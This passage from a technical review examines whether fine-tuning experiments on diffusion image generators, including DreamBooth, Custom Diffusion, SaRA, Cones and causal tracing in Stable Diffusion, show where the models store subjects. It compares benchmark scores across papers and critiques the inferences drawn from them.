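| All U-Net weights (DreamBooth) | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| All U-Net weights and the vector for V* | 0.795 | 0.748 |
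| Cross-attention keys and values and the vector for V* (Custom Diffusion) | 0.795 | 0.775 |

Custom Diffusion equalled a variant of itself that trains all the weights on text alignment, and beat it slightly on image alignment. People who compared pictures from the two slightly preferred Custom Diffusion, choosing it 55% of the time for matching the prompt and 54% for likeness. Textual Inversion had led on image alignment, but in a later test on 101 subjects it tied with DreamBooth at 0.752, while Custom Diffusion scored 0.744.

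The last two rows do not isolate a site, because both runs also trained the vector for V*, and Textual Inversion shows that training this vector alone can teach a subject. Kumari and colleagues also trained only the keys and values, keeping the vector at its starting value. Image alignment fell from 0.774 to 0.733, while text alignment rose from 0.795 to 0.816. They concluded that in this case "the model is not able to learn the target concept".

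That conclusion may be too strong. When the word's vector was left unchanged, image alignment for the dog fell only from 0.684 to 0.663, and for a wooden pot it rose. DreamBooth, which also leaves the vector unchanged, scored 0.674 for the dog. But the tables give no image-alignment score for the base model drawing an ordinary dog, so we can't tell how much of the 0.663 comes from resembling this particular dog rather than dogs in general. The well-known result therefore supports the claim that changing the keys and values together with the word's vector is enough to teach a subject, but the evidence that the keys and values are enough by themselves is much weaker.

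### Singular values

Any weight matrix can take the form

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which set how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction. *SVDiff* (2023) personalizes Stable Diffusion by training only these stretch factors. Its pictures and alignment scores were similar to DreamBooth's, while Custom Diffusion tended to underfit the photographs. *SVFit* (2024), which also trains singular values, even reports better subject detail than DreamBooth, but it compares the pictures only by eye.

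Hegde, Kaur and Tiwari (2025), in *VectorFit*, give numbers for a related site. They trained singular values and biases in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with

$$W = U(\Sigma + \Delta\Sigma)V^\top, \qquad b = b_0 + \Delta b$$

where $b_0$ is the original bias. This was 0.04% of the parameters. On the DreamBooth subjects it reached a DINO score of 0.642 and a CLIP-T score of 0.289, compared with 0.651 and 0.293 for training everything. A LoRA edit with the same number of parameters reached 0.636 and 0.286. The table has no error margins, so these gaps may mean little, but all three runs clearly taught the model something about the subjects.

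A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 1,000 singular values, and changing one of them generally alters all million entries. Training the singular values therefore involves few parameters, but the resulting edit is spread across the whole matrix, so the singular values are not a specific location in the network, unlike the cross-attention layers.

### Low-rank updates and random directions

LoRA edits also spread over whole matrices, and researchers can attach them to almost any layer. *Diffu-LoRA* compares several setups on 12 subjects with the same DreamBooth losses: training all weights in the transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion's denoiser, LoRA in the attention layers only, and LoRA in all six linear layers of each selected block. The paper's own method, which learns how much rank each layer needs and prunes the rest, had the highest text alignment on every subject. This comparison is better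 evidence about placement than scores from separate papers, although it concerns how best to allocate a limited number of parameters.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HyperDreamBooth*, shrank the LoRA edit much further by making most of it random. For each weight matrix, the change is

$$\Delta W = A_{\text{aux}}\, A_{\text{train}}\, B_{\text{train}}\, B_{\text{aux}}$$

The outer matrices, $A_{\text{aux}}$ and $B_{\text{aux}}$, start with random perpendicular directions and stay frozen. Training changes only the inner two, which contain 100 and 50 numbers. The edit has 150 trainable numbers per weight matrix and about 30,000 in total, which implies roughly 200 weight matrices. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA edit has about 386,000 trainable numbers. The edit covers the text encoder and the self-attention and cross-attention layers of the U-Net.

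The directions were random, so there was no special reason to expect the base model to store faces along them. Ruiz and colleagues still found that training within this tiny space gave strong likenesses. Their result parallels the random-subspace experiments on intrinsic dimension, but in a working image generator.

The published scores are less direct evidence because they cover only faces, each learned from one photograph, and measure a longer procedure. A separate network, trained on 15,000 photographs of faces, predicts the 30,000 numbers from the new photograph. Then 40 steps of ordinary LoRA training at a higher rank refine the result. The full procedure scored 0.473 on DINO, compared with 0.441 for DreamBooth and 0.289 for Textual Inversion. The version without refinement, which is the closest test of the random directions, scored 0.414. According to Ruiz and colleagues, those unrefined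 faces usually have the right hair colour, skin colour and facial hair but lack fine details. The scores therefore show that 30,000 numbers along random directions can bring a face close to the right person, but not that they can capture everything distinctive about it.

### Parameters that the base model lacks or hardly uses

Some methods teach the subject by training a part added to the pretrained model. *ShadowPEFT* (2026) adds a second, smaller network beside the pretrained one and trains that. On the DreamBooth task it reached a DINO score of 0.693 and a CLIP-I score of 0.823, compared with 0.644 and 0.793 for DreamBooth fine-tuning of all 859.5 million parameters. The base model cannot have stored its subjects in this added network, or in the new word that Textual Inversion adds, because neither existed during pretraining.

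*SaRA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about weights the model already has. This addresses the possible objection that added parameters are a special case and that the dispute is about existing weights. In four versions of Stable Diffusion, *SaRA* set weights with absolute values up to 0.001 to zero. It measured the damage with the CLIP score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when a set of generated pictures is more like a set of real ones. Neither changed much, and the FID improved slightly in some cases.

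They then froze the other weights and trained only these small ones. On five visual styles, training the 50 million smallest weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an average FID of 134.96 and a CLIP score of 27.08. Training all 860 million gave 133.69 and 26.42. Training only the nearly idle weights therefore taught the model the styles about as well as training the whole network, and the resulting model followed prompts slightly better.

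Hu and colleagues also examined why these weights were small. They continued to train a face generator on its original data and tracked the smallest 1% of its weights. By the end, only about 1% of that group was still below the threshold, while other weights had fallen below it. Whether a weight is small seems to depend largely on when training stopped, which explains how a weight can have almost no effect now and still be trainable.

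This result resembles the hand-made network in which an idle unit could learn a new output, and it is the most informative of these experiments for the present question. Within one family of models, the same kind of site had almost no measurable normal role but was still enough for new learning. However, FID and CLIP scores average over many pictures, so they could miss the loss of a few particular subjects. The main experiments also taught styles rather than subjects. *FeRA* (2025) reports a comparison for subjects, in which SaRA scored higher than full training on DreamBooth-style customization with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.0.

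### Biases, normalization and scale factors

*DiffFit* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained biases, normalization parameters, class-label vectors and newly added scale factors. Each scale factor multiplies a layer's output and starts at 1, so it has no effect until training changes it. In DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels instead of text, the trained parameters make up 0.12% of the total.

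The main experiments adapted this model to eight new image collections, including food, birds, flowers and cars. DiffFit reached an average FID of 15.39, compared with 16.59 for training all weights. BitFit, a baseline that tunes biases, reached 16.82 with 0.09% of the parameters. These are strong results for such small sites, but each collection covers a whole domain with many pictures, and learning to draw birds in general is a different task from learning one particular bird from four photographs.

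LoRA's results in the same paper show that success or failure at one task is a poor guide to the other. LoRA did very badly on the eight collections, with an average FID of about 81. But when Xie and colleagues used it to teach Stable Diffusion single subjects, they judged its pictures to be similar in quality to DreamBooth's.

Xie and colleagues also tested DiffFit in that small single-subject experiment in the supplement. They added scale factors to all attention layers and trained them together with the biases, the layer normalization and the subject's word vector. Together, these make up less than 1% of the 859 million parameters that DreamBooth trains. The pictures again looked about as good as DreamBooth's, but Xie and colleagues report no scores. Because they also trained the word vector, the experiment does not establish that biases, normalization or scale factors can teach a subject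 without it.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taught a diffusion model a single subject by training only its biases or only its normalization parameters. VectorFit trains biases together with singular values, and its test on subjects does not separate their effects. The theorems and the experiments on random networks make it plausible that bias-only or normalization-only training would work, but the question is open for image generators and single subjects.

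The methods closest to training normalization parameters adjust the scales and shifts that a diffusion transformer computes from the prompt and the denoising step. *TokenVerse* (2025) learns a separate offset to these values for each word in a picture's caption, such as "dog" or "hat", and a user can combine these offsets in new pictures. *Mod-Adapter* (2025) trains a module in advance to predict such offsets for concepts outside its training data. Both papers suggest that scaling and shifting activations can carry a subject's appearance, but neither trains the base model's own normalization parameters.

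### A subject without any change to the weights

A diffusion model can also depict a new subject without any weight changes for that subject. The user supplies a photograph with the prompt, and an image encoder turns the photograph into features that steer the generator. This requires training the encoder or the connecting layers beforehand, usually on a large collection of pictures, but the same weights then work for every subject.

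In tests by Shrestha and colleagues on Stable Diffusion XL, IP-Adapter Plus, one method of this kind, reached a DINO score of 0.693 and a CLIP-I score of 0.825, which is a fair likeness without training on the subject. About a hundred steps of training on each subject's photographs raise the scores of such methods further. Across the four methods they compared, the DINO score rose by 0.025 to 0.076, and the weakest methods gained most.

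In Shrestha and colleagues' own method, a network predicts LoRA weights for the cross-attention layers from the subject's photographs, so the generator's weights change for every subject without being trained on it. The method reached a DINO score of 0.739, not far below that of real photographs. However, this version was built on IP-Adapter Plus, so the photograph probably also influenced the generated image directly, and the score does not measure the effect of the predicted weights alone.

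These methods are a problem for the inference that a model stores a subject wherever the change that taught it was made. No weights change, so the details of the user's dog come from the photograph and last only while the picture is being generated. The frozen weights turn those details into a dog. The same inference would imply that the generator stores its subjects in its input, which nobody believes about the dogs it could already generate.

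### Why scores from different papers cannot rank the sites

It would be tempting to put all these DINO scores in one table and call the highest site the best. But the scores for DreamBooth alone differ widely between papers, even though it always trains the full model:

| Where the DreamBooth score appears | DINO score |
|---|---|
| Original paper, on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 |
| VectorFit | 0.651 |
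| ShadowPEFT | 0.644 |
| *Preserve and Personalize*, default learning rate | 0.603 |
| *Preserve and Personalize*, lower learning rate | 0.571 |

The range is almost 0.1. In Hegde and colleagues' comparison, the gap between training everything and training 0.04% of the parameters was only 0.009.

The last two rows come from *Preserve and Personalize* (2025), which changed only the learning rate in DreamBooth, from 0.000005 to 0.000002. The DINO score fell from 0.603 to 0.571, while text alignment rose from 0.279 to 0.310. The lower rate made the model follow the prompt more closely and reproduce the subject less faithfully, much as stopping training earlier would. Two sites with different scores may therefore just be at different points on the same trade-off.

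These settings vary widely between papers. For DreamBooth, Kumari and colleagues used 2,500 steps, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000001, while *Decoupled Guidance* (2026) lists 800 steps, a batch size of 1 and a learning rate 500 times as high. Kumari and colleagues also used different settings for different methods. They trained Custom Diffusion for 250 steps, its all-weights variant for 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate, and Textual Inversion for 5,000 steps. Removing the random resizing lowered Custom Diffusion's image alignment from 0.775 to 0.736. Training the whole U-Net instead of the keys and values made a smaller difference.

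Shrestha and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires the same base model and the same number of fine-tuning steps. Both would help, but identical settings can still favour one site over another, because the parameters in a small site usually have to change more to produce the same effect. When Xie and colleagues varied the learning rate for DiffFit on pictures of food, FID improved from 15.68 at the pretraining rate to 8.19 at ten times that rate. Anyone who tested only the pretraining rate would have concluded that this site learns poorly. Each site needs its own tuning, and the comparison should cover the whole trade-off between likeness to the subject and adherence to the prompt.

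### What differences in quality do show

Differences within one well-controlled experiment are still informative. They mostly concern how flexible an edit is and what else it disturbs.

Textual Inversion's low text alignment seems to be one of the more robust differences. Kumari and colleagues tracked both scores throughout training, and Textual Inversion's text alignment stayed well below that of the other methods, so stopping at a different point would not have removed the gap. With two new subjects in one picture, its text alignment dropped to 0.544, compared with 0.801 for Custom Diffusion trained on both subjects together. A single vector apparently makes it hard to keep a subject separate from the rest of the scene. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, though, because Textual Inversion's contained only V*, while Custom Diffusion's also contained the class noun.

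DreamBooth leaked more into other prompts than Custom Diffusion did, but the difference may not come only from the sites they train. After DreamBooth training, the FID on a standard set of everyday photographs was between 17.35 and 20.57, depending on the subject. For Custom Diffusion it was between 16.05 and 17.21, close to the base model's 16.35. The two methods also protect the subject's class in different ways, since DreamBooth trains on pictures the model generated itself and Custom Diffusion trains on real photographs.

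Kumari and colleagues' other tests suggest that the choice of protective pictures matters more than the site. They used the kernel inception distance (KID), which is similar to FID, to compare generated pictures with real ones of the same kind of object. Custom Diffusion's KID was 20.96 with real protective pictures and 34.70 with generated ones, close to DreamBooth's 32.53. Training the whole U-Net with real protective pictures gave 19.27. Restricting training to the keys and values did not prevent leakage. When they taught the model "moongate", a circular garden gate, without protective pictures, the prompt "photo of a moon" began to produce gates.

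Hu and colleagues found a difference that probably does depend on what the weights were doing before. On one of the visual styles, they also tried training the largest weights and a random selection:

| Weights that training changed | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, with the full SaRA method | 131.56 | 27.34 |
| Random selection | 133.57 | 26.58 |
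| Largest | 130.55 | 25.42 |

Training the largest weights fitted the style slightly better than the other choices but did the most harm to prompt-following, presumably because the model was already relying on those weights. If so, the model may hardly have been using a site that can be trained without side effects, which is the opposite of what the storage inference assumes. However, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that DreamBooth preserves other content better when it trains only the blocks most responsible for the subject's class. Good preservation is therefore possible whether the model was already relying on the trained site or hardly using it.

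Cross-attention keys and values have a further practical advantage, which is that users can merge subjects learned separately. Let $W_0$ be one of the base model's key or value matrices, and let $C$ hold the text features of the words for the new subjects. The separately trained models turn those features into certain keys or values, $Y$. Kumari and colleagues look for a single matrix $W$ that gives the new words the same outputs while disturbing about a thousand other captions, $C_{\text{reg}}$, as little as possible:

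$$\min_W \lVert W C_{\text{reg}}^\top - W_0 C_{\text{reg}}^\top \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad W C^\top = Y$$

This has an exact solution, which takes about two seconds to compute. The solution exists because keys and values are linear functions of the text features, so changing them for one set of words can leave them largely unchanged for others. The calculation requires only that the text features be sufficiently independent of one another, so it would work even if $W_0$ were a random matrix that stored no subjects.

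## Weight changes and selected neurons: what they show about a new subject

The experiments above judge an edit site by the pictures the edited model produces. Other researchers have looked at the weights themselves. Some train a whole model on something new and measure which layers change most, while others search for individual weights whose change makes a new subject appear. Both approaches have encouraged the idea that a subject is stored in a particular place in the model, although both measure how the model responds to training.

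### Which layers change most

Kumari and colleagues trained every weight in Stable Diffusion's U-Net on photographs of moongates and then computed, for each layer $l$,

$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert \theta_l' - \theta_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}$$

where $\theta_l$ are the layer's original weights and $\theta_l'$ its weights after training. Dividing by the length of the original weights makes large and small layers easier to compare. The cross-attention layers had by far the highest average, although they hold only 5% of the parameters, and other sets of photographs gave similar results. Kumari and colleagues concluded only that cross-attention "plays a significant role during fine-tuning". The measurement supports that. It could hardly show where the base model stored moongates, because they chose moongates as something the base model drew badly.

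They took the idea of measuring weight changes from *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2020), which read a small change as a sign of importance. In that paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small five-layer image generator on about 200,000 photographs of faces and then on about 80,000 emoji faces. The last layer changed least, so they inferred that some of its weights were especially important and that later training should preserve them. The Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's fit to its own pictures depends on each weight, was also much higher in the last layer than elsewhere. On this reading, the layers that change most are those that can change with the least harm to the model. Their network was of a different type from a diffusion model, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that researchers do not agree on what a large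 change means.

In some tasks, other layers change more than cross-attention. Chavhan, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Upcycling Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Multi-Task Capabilities*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL on three tasks that start from an existing picture: editing it, raising its resolution and filling in a missing part. The feed-forward layers changed most. When they trained one type of layer at a time, the feed-forward layers gave the best results on all three tasks, and the cross-attention layers gave the worst.

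However, Chavhan and colleagues measured the raw length of the change without dividing it by the length of the original weights. If every weight moves by the same amount, a layer with four times as many weights has twice the raw change, so this measure favours the large feed-forward matrices. This might partly explain why their ranking differs from Kumari and colleagues' ranking.

Shentu, Watson and Al Moubayed (2024), in *Textual Localization*, applied the relative measure within cross-attention. Over six objects, the value weights changed most, and the key and query weights changed less. This fits the description of values as the "What" pathway. They then compared three sets of trainable weights:

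| Weights that training changed | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 0.529 | 0.263 |
| Queries and values | 0.514 | 0.266 |
| Keys and values | 0.523 | 0.267 |

The scores are close, so it made little difference whether the queries, the keys or both were trained alongside the values. All three sets include the values, so the comparison does not show whether the weights that changed most were necessary for learning the objects.

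### What determines how far a layer moves

After one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the relative change is

$$\Delta_l = \frac{\eta\, \lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights. The result depends on the gradient, the learning rate and the size of the original weights, and none of these directly measures what the layer stores.

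The gradient is closely related to the leverage described in the theory section. There, $z$ was the change in the outputs that the user wants and $J_S$ the matrix of derivatives for a site $S$. If the loss is half the squared error, the squared length of the site's gradient at the start of training is

$$\lVert J_S^\top z \rVert^2 = z^\top K_S\, z$$

where $K_S$ is the site's neural tangent kernel. A layer moves far at first if small changes in it have a large effect on the outputs that the new subject requires. It can have this leverage whether or not it stores anything about other subjects. The kernel also explains why the length of an edit is hard to interpret. A site with high leverage needs only a short edit when it trains alone, but it moves furthest when all sites train together.

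The relative change also depends on the size of the original weights, which can be partly arbitrary. In a cross-attention layer, an output matrix $W_O$ multiplies the averaged values. Doubling the value matrix $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ does not change any picture. But the gradient for $W_V$ is then half as large and its weights are twice as large, so its relative change after one step falls to a quarter, while that of $W_O$ rises fourfold. The layer that changes most can therefore differ between two models that draw identical pictures.

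Many fine-tuning runs use Adam, an optimizer that makes the size of each weight's step depend much less on the size of its gradient. If every weight moves by about 0.001, a layer whose weights typically have size 0.02 changes by 5%, while a layer whose weights typically have size 0.1 changes by 1%. In such a run, the ranking of layers by relative change may largely reflect which layers started with small weights. After one step, the learning rate affects the ranking only if it differs between layers.

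The task determines $z$, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies. To learn the word "moongate", a model has to connect text with a shape, and the text enters the U-Net through cross-attention. In Chavhan and colleagues' tasks, the model receives the original picture through extra channels in its first layer, and much of the new information therefore does not come from the text. The location of the largest change depends on the task the model learns next, so it does not show where the model already stores what it draws.

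### How Cones selects weights

Cones selects individual weights instead of whole layers. Liu and colleagues call these weights "concept neurons", although in an artificial network "neuron" usually means a unit that combines many weighted inputs. The name is an analogy with cells in the human brain that respond to particular people or objects.

They searched only the layers that compute keys and values in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They justified this by saying that Kumari and colleagues had shown that these layers dominate the generation of subjects, but Kumari and colleagues made a weaker claim. Because the search excluded other layers, a successful result cannot show that these layers are better than others.

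The search uses the DreamBooth loss for the new subject, including the term that preserves ordinary members of its class. Take one weight $\theta$ and shrink it slightly to $\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ just below 1. To first order, the loss becomes

$$L(\alpha\theta) \approx L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Shrinking the weight therefore lowers the loss when

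$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

and Liu and colleagues define a concept neuron as a weight that meets this condition. For example, if a weight is 0.4 and its gradient is 0.5, the product is 0.2, and shrinking the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.002. If the weight is −0.4 with the same gradient, shrinking it raises the loss by the same amount. They consider only shrinking because it has a natural limit at zero, while a weight could grow without limit.

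Taken literally, this definition is very broad. If the signs of the weights and their gradients were unrelated, half of all weights would qualify. In practice, the selection comes from a threshold and a longer search:

1. Give every weight a multiplier $\xi$ that starts at 1, so that the network uses $\xi\theta$ in place of $\theta$.
2. Train only the multipliers on the subject's loss. Each step changes a multiplier by about $-\rho\,\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\rho$ is the learning rate, so the multiplier keeps a running total of the product in the definition.
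3. Set to zero every weight whose multiplier has fallen below a threshold, and return all other weights to their original values.

The output is a mask that lists the weights to set to zero. For a single subject, the mask covers on average 1.32% of the parameters in the attention layers. With those weights set to zero, a prompt for the V* cat produces the user's cat, and the attention map for V* shows the subject's outline.

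Liu and colleagues compared Cones with three other methods on single subjects. Both scores are CLIP similarities:

| Method | Image alignment | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cones | 0.725 | 0.361 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.722 | 0.352 |
| DreamBooth | 0.731 | 0.344 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.744 | 0.312 |

Cones had the highest text alignment and about the same likeness as Custom Diffusion. In a study with 50 human judges, it also came first for matching the prompt, with 28% of the votes, but third for likeness, with 25%. So setting a small share of the attention weights to zero is enough to teach a subject about as well as established methods do.

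### Why the selected weights need not have stored the subject

The base model had never learned the user's cat. Liu and colleagues select the mask using the loss on the new photographs, so their search finds weights that are useful to change in order to produce this cat. They instead explain the result by saying that a small cluster of weights "dominate the generation of this subject". Applying the finished mask requires no more training, but finding it takes 1,000 training steps on the user's photographs. By comparison, they trained DreamBooth for 800 steps and Custom Diffusion for 600, although with different batch sizes.

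The effect of zeroing is also evidence against storage. In Cones, setting the selected weights to zero makes the subject appear in the pictures, whereas zeroing weights that held the subject should remove it. The comparison with brain cells fails here, since nobody would expect a person to start recognizing a stranger after losing the cells that represent that stranger.

Removing the selected weights can produce the new subject even if those weights had not been suppressing something already there. Suppose that an output is the sum of two terms, $0.5x - 0.5x = 0$, and the new subject requires $0.5x$. Setting the second weight to zero produces exactly that. With 20 such terms of both signs, there are about a million ways to choose which ones to delete, and the remaining sums cover a wide range of values, many of which the network never had to produce before. A search over millions of weights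 has vastly more choices.

Cones is fine-tuning with a restricted edit. It changes each weight in the mask by $-\theta_i$, which sets it to zero, and leaves every other weight unchanged. This edit can still hold a lot of detail. The mask for a single subject averages 1.43 megabytes, about 14 times the size of the file Perfusion saves per subject, so the pattern of zeros could itself carry much of the cat's appearance. Similarly, Williams and colleagues taught a random network to recognize handwritten digits just by switching its units on or off.

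The preservation term in the loss may steer the search away from weights that hold relevant knowledge. If ordinary pictures of cats depend on a weight, shrinking it tends to raise this term, so the weight is less likely to enter the mask. The search therefore favours weights that the model can lose without drawing ordinary cats much worse. These could resemble the weights with little effect that SaRA trained, although Liu and colleagues do not report how large the selected weights are.

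### Overlap between masks

Liu and colleagues also compared the masks for a cat and a wooden pot in one layer. The masks shared only 2.42% of their selected weights, which the researchers took as evidence that the model keeps subjects well separated.

Sparse masks rarely overlap much, though. Two masks that each contained a random 1.32% of a layer's weights would share about 0.7% of the combined set. The measured overlap is small, but it is more than three times that figure if the masks were about as dense in this layer as on average. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence of separation. The layer's name in the code suggests that it belongs to self-attention, which does not take the text as input. If so, the search went beyond the text-driven weights that Kumari and colleagues trained.

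In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues searched from scratch for one mask covering both subjects. This joint mask shared 53.27% of its weights with the combination of the two separate masks, and they report that both versions worked about equally well. The overlap is far above chance, so the search tends to find the same useful weights again, but nearly half of the selection could change without much effect on the result. If the subjects had fixed places in the model, two successful searches should agree more closely. The first-order theory predicts partial agreement, since many different edits solve the same equations and weights with high leverage appear in many of the solutions.

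### The case for concept neurons

Two other results seem more favourable to Liu and colleagues' reading. The first is that masks can be combined. When they set to zero every weight that was in the cat's mask, the pot's mask or both, the model could draw both subjects in one picture without further training. The pictures were visibly better than those from Custom Diffusion's method for merging subjects without training. With some extra training on the combined masks, Cones could draw four subjects together, and it had the highest text and image alignment of the four methods for two, three and four subjects. One might expect these results if each subject had its own small set of weights.

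Second, Liu and colleagues trained the selected weights at three levels of numerical precision (32-bit, 16-bit and only four possible values), and also simply set the weights to zero. The sample pictures looked similar in all four cases, which suggests that the choice of weights matters more than their exact new values.

Both results show that the masks are useful and robust, but they have other explanations. Small edits add up in any network where the first-order approximation holds:

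$$f(\theta + \delta_1 + \delta_2) \approx f(\theta) + J\delta_1 + J\delta_2$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to all the parameters. If $\delta_1$ teaches the cat and hardly affects other prompts, and $\delta_2$ does the same for the pot, their sum teaches both. This holds whichever parameters the two edits change. Setting a weight to zero is not a small change for that weight, so the approximation may be rough, but the same reasoning could still explain much of the result.

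Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse High Rank Adapters*, suggest that sparsity itself helps edits to combine. Their most informative test used a language model and three question-answering tasks. For each task, they trained 1% of the weights, chosen only because they were the largest, and then added the three edits together. They did this once with the same weights for all three tasks and once with separate weights for each:

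| Edit | Average accuracy, one task at a time | Average accuracy, edits combined |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 78.41% | 67.33% |
| Sparse, same weights for every task | 78.45% | 74.02% |
| Sparse, separate weights for each task | 77.54% | 73.92% |

The sparse edits combined much better than LoRA edits, even when all three tasks used the same weights. Giving each task its own weights made almost no difference to the combined result. The ability to combine edits is therefore poor evidence that each one changes a separate storage place, at least in language models. In image generation, Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that sparse edits for two visual styles combined better than LoRA edits, but they judged this mainly from sample pictures.

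A simpler explanation for the precision result is that the search has already run for 1,000 steps to find weights that work well when set to zero, so finer control over their values may add little.

### Masks chosen in other ways

Finding out whether the selected weights are special requires comparing them with other weights. The Cones preprint reports no test with a random mask or a mask in other layers. Later studies made related comparisons.

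Bhardwaj and colleagues trained about 2% of the weights in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using several kinds of mask. One of them selects the weights with the largest absolute value of weight times gradient, which is close to the Cones criterion except that it ignores the sign. Another simply takes evenly spaced rows or columns of each matrix plus its diagonal, without considering the task at all. They scored the pictures with a model that predicts human preferences:

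| Mask | Painting style | "Blue fire" style |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced rows or columns plus diagonal | 31.2 | 34.2 |
| Largest gradient | 30.3 | 34.2 |
| Largest weight times gradient | 29.8 | 33.7 |

The mask chosen without regard to the task did at least as well as the two that depended on it. The differences are smaller than the reported spread of about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so all three probably worked about equally well. The score measures how appealing a picture is, not how closely it matches the style, and the experiment taught styles instead of subjects. Bhardwaj and colleagues also taught Stable Diffusion XL one particular vase, but they show only sample pictures. The choice of mask can matter more on language tasks, where the evenly spaced mask did poorly, probably because it allows too few kinds of change.

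### Removing general-purpose weights from the selection

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, addressed a different problem with selected weights. They wanted to teach one model a series of subjects without making it forget the earlier ones, so they looked for a small set of weights to train for each subject. Their method first scores each key and value weight in the cross-attention layers by

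$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert c_j \rVert$$

where $c_j$ is the part of the text features that the weight multiplies. It keeps the top 30% of each row. The text is a caption that another model writes for each of the user's photographs, and a weight stays in the selection only if it passes for every photograph.

When Liao and colleagues repeated the selection with a range of different prompts, about 53% of the selected weights were the same every time. They concluded that these weights serve image generation in general, and they called them general neurons. To find them, they ran the selection on 20 varied prompts and kept the weights that passed for all of them. They then subtracted this set from each subject's selection:

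$$M_{\text{concept}} = M_{\text{base}} \wedge \neg M_{\text{general}}$$

This left about 5% of the weights in the layers they searched, or 0.13% of the model's parameters. Training changes only these weights and the vector for V*, while the general neurons stay in the model unchanged.

The large overlap shows that a selection made for a single subject, such as the user's cat, can include weights that score just as highly for a beach or a car. Cones does not subtract such weights, although its preservation term and its use of gradients may exclude some of them. Even after Liao and colleagues subtracted them, their selections for two different subjects shared, on average, 24% of their combined weights. Two random selections of 5% would share less than 3%.

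The score itself produces part of this overlap, because its factor $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for every prompt and large weights therefore tend to pass every time. The subtraction then removes mainly weights that are large or that multiply consistently large text features. Liao and colleagues do not test what each group does in the base model. The remaining weights cannot be specific to one individual, because the selection depends on the photographs only through their captions. Two brown dogs with the same captions would get the same mask, so the details that distinguish them have to come from the training that follows.

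Liao and colleagues also trained the same number of randomly chosen weights. The selected weights scored 74.88 on image alignment and 76.95 on text alignment, against 73.15 and 73.30 for the random ones, so the selection helped, especially with following prompts. It is harder to say how much the random weights learned, because both runs also trained the vector for V*. Textual Inversion, which trains only that vector, scored 72.76 and 72.69 in the same study, so most of the likeness in the random run may have come from the vector.

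## Causal mediation analysis: where existing concepts act in image generators

Finding what a component normally does requires intervening on the base model while it generates a subject it can already generate. Mediation analysis is the standard method. It changes what a chosen component computes and measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through that component. In an image generator, the input might be the word "dog" in the prompt, and the output might be the dog in the picture.

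### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing is a form of mediation analysis that researchers had used to look for factual knowledge in language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a caption such as "a photo of a dog in a forest", it requires three kinds of run:

1. Clean run: the model draws the picture as usual, and the experimenter keeps the activations, the numbers that each layer computes along the way.
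2. Corrupted run: the experimenter adds random noise to the vector for "dog", and the picture no longer matches the caption.
3. Restored run: the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but gives one layer its clean activations back at every denoising step. If the dog returns, that layer's activations are enough to bring it back.

The third run has to be repeated for every layer under test. The U-Net has 70 of them and the text encoder 24.

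The size of a layer's indirect effect is the difference that restoring it makes to the CLIP score, the similarity between the picture and the caption $c$:

$$\text{IE}_i = \left|\, \text{CLIP}(x_i^{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}}, c) \,\right|$$

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared the scores of the restored pictures directly. To set a threshold above which a layer counts as causal, they had people mark the layers whose restoration produced a picture faithful to the caption, using ten prompts per attribute. The threshold is the lowest average score among the layers that passed on all ten prompts. A layer just below it may still contribute, so "non-causal" means only that restoring that layer alone was not enough.

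The captions for objects combined everyday things, such as a dog, a cup or a pizza, with seven places. The CLIP score for a caption about a dog depends on whether the picture contains a dog and hardly at all on which dog it is. The method therefore traces classes, whereas a claim about where a model stores subjects concerns the details that distinguish one member of a class from another.

### Many causal layers in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

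Basu and colleagues found causal layers throughout the U-Net, most densely in the half that enlarges the image again. Different attributes had different causal layers, as these examples show:

| What the caption specified | A layer that restored it | A layer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Object | ResNet layer in the second block | First cross-attention layer |
| Style | First self-attention layer | Cross-attention layer in the third block |
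| Colour | Feed-forward layer in the second block | Feed-forward layer in the middle block |
| Action | Cross-attention layer in the middle block | Cross-attention layer in the third block |

The cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, with exceptions such as the middle block's role in actions. Basu and colleagues concluded that a significant amount of the model's knowledge is in the self-attention layers and the ResNet layers, which are groups of convolutions with a shortcut around them.

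Causal mediation analysis identified a single causal state in the text encoder for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject's name. The layer's position may partly explain this. The encoder processes each word using the words before it, so noise in "dog" spreads to the words after it, layer by layer. Restoring the first layer's output gives all later layers cleaner input, but by the time a later layer is restored, much of the noise has already spread. An early layer could therefore be identified as causal even if its weights store nothing about dogs.

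### The contrast with teaching through cross-attention

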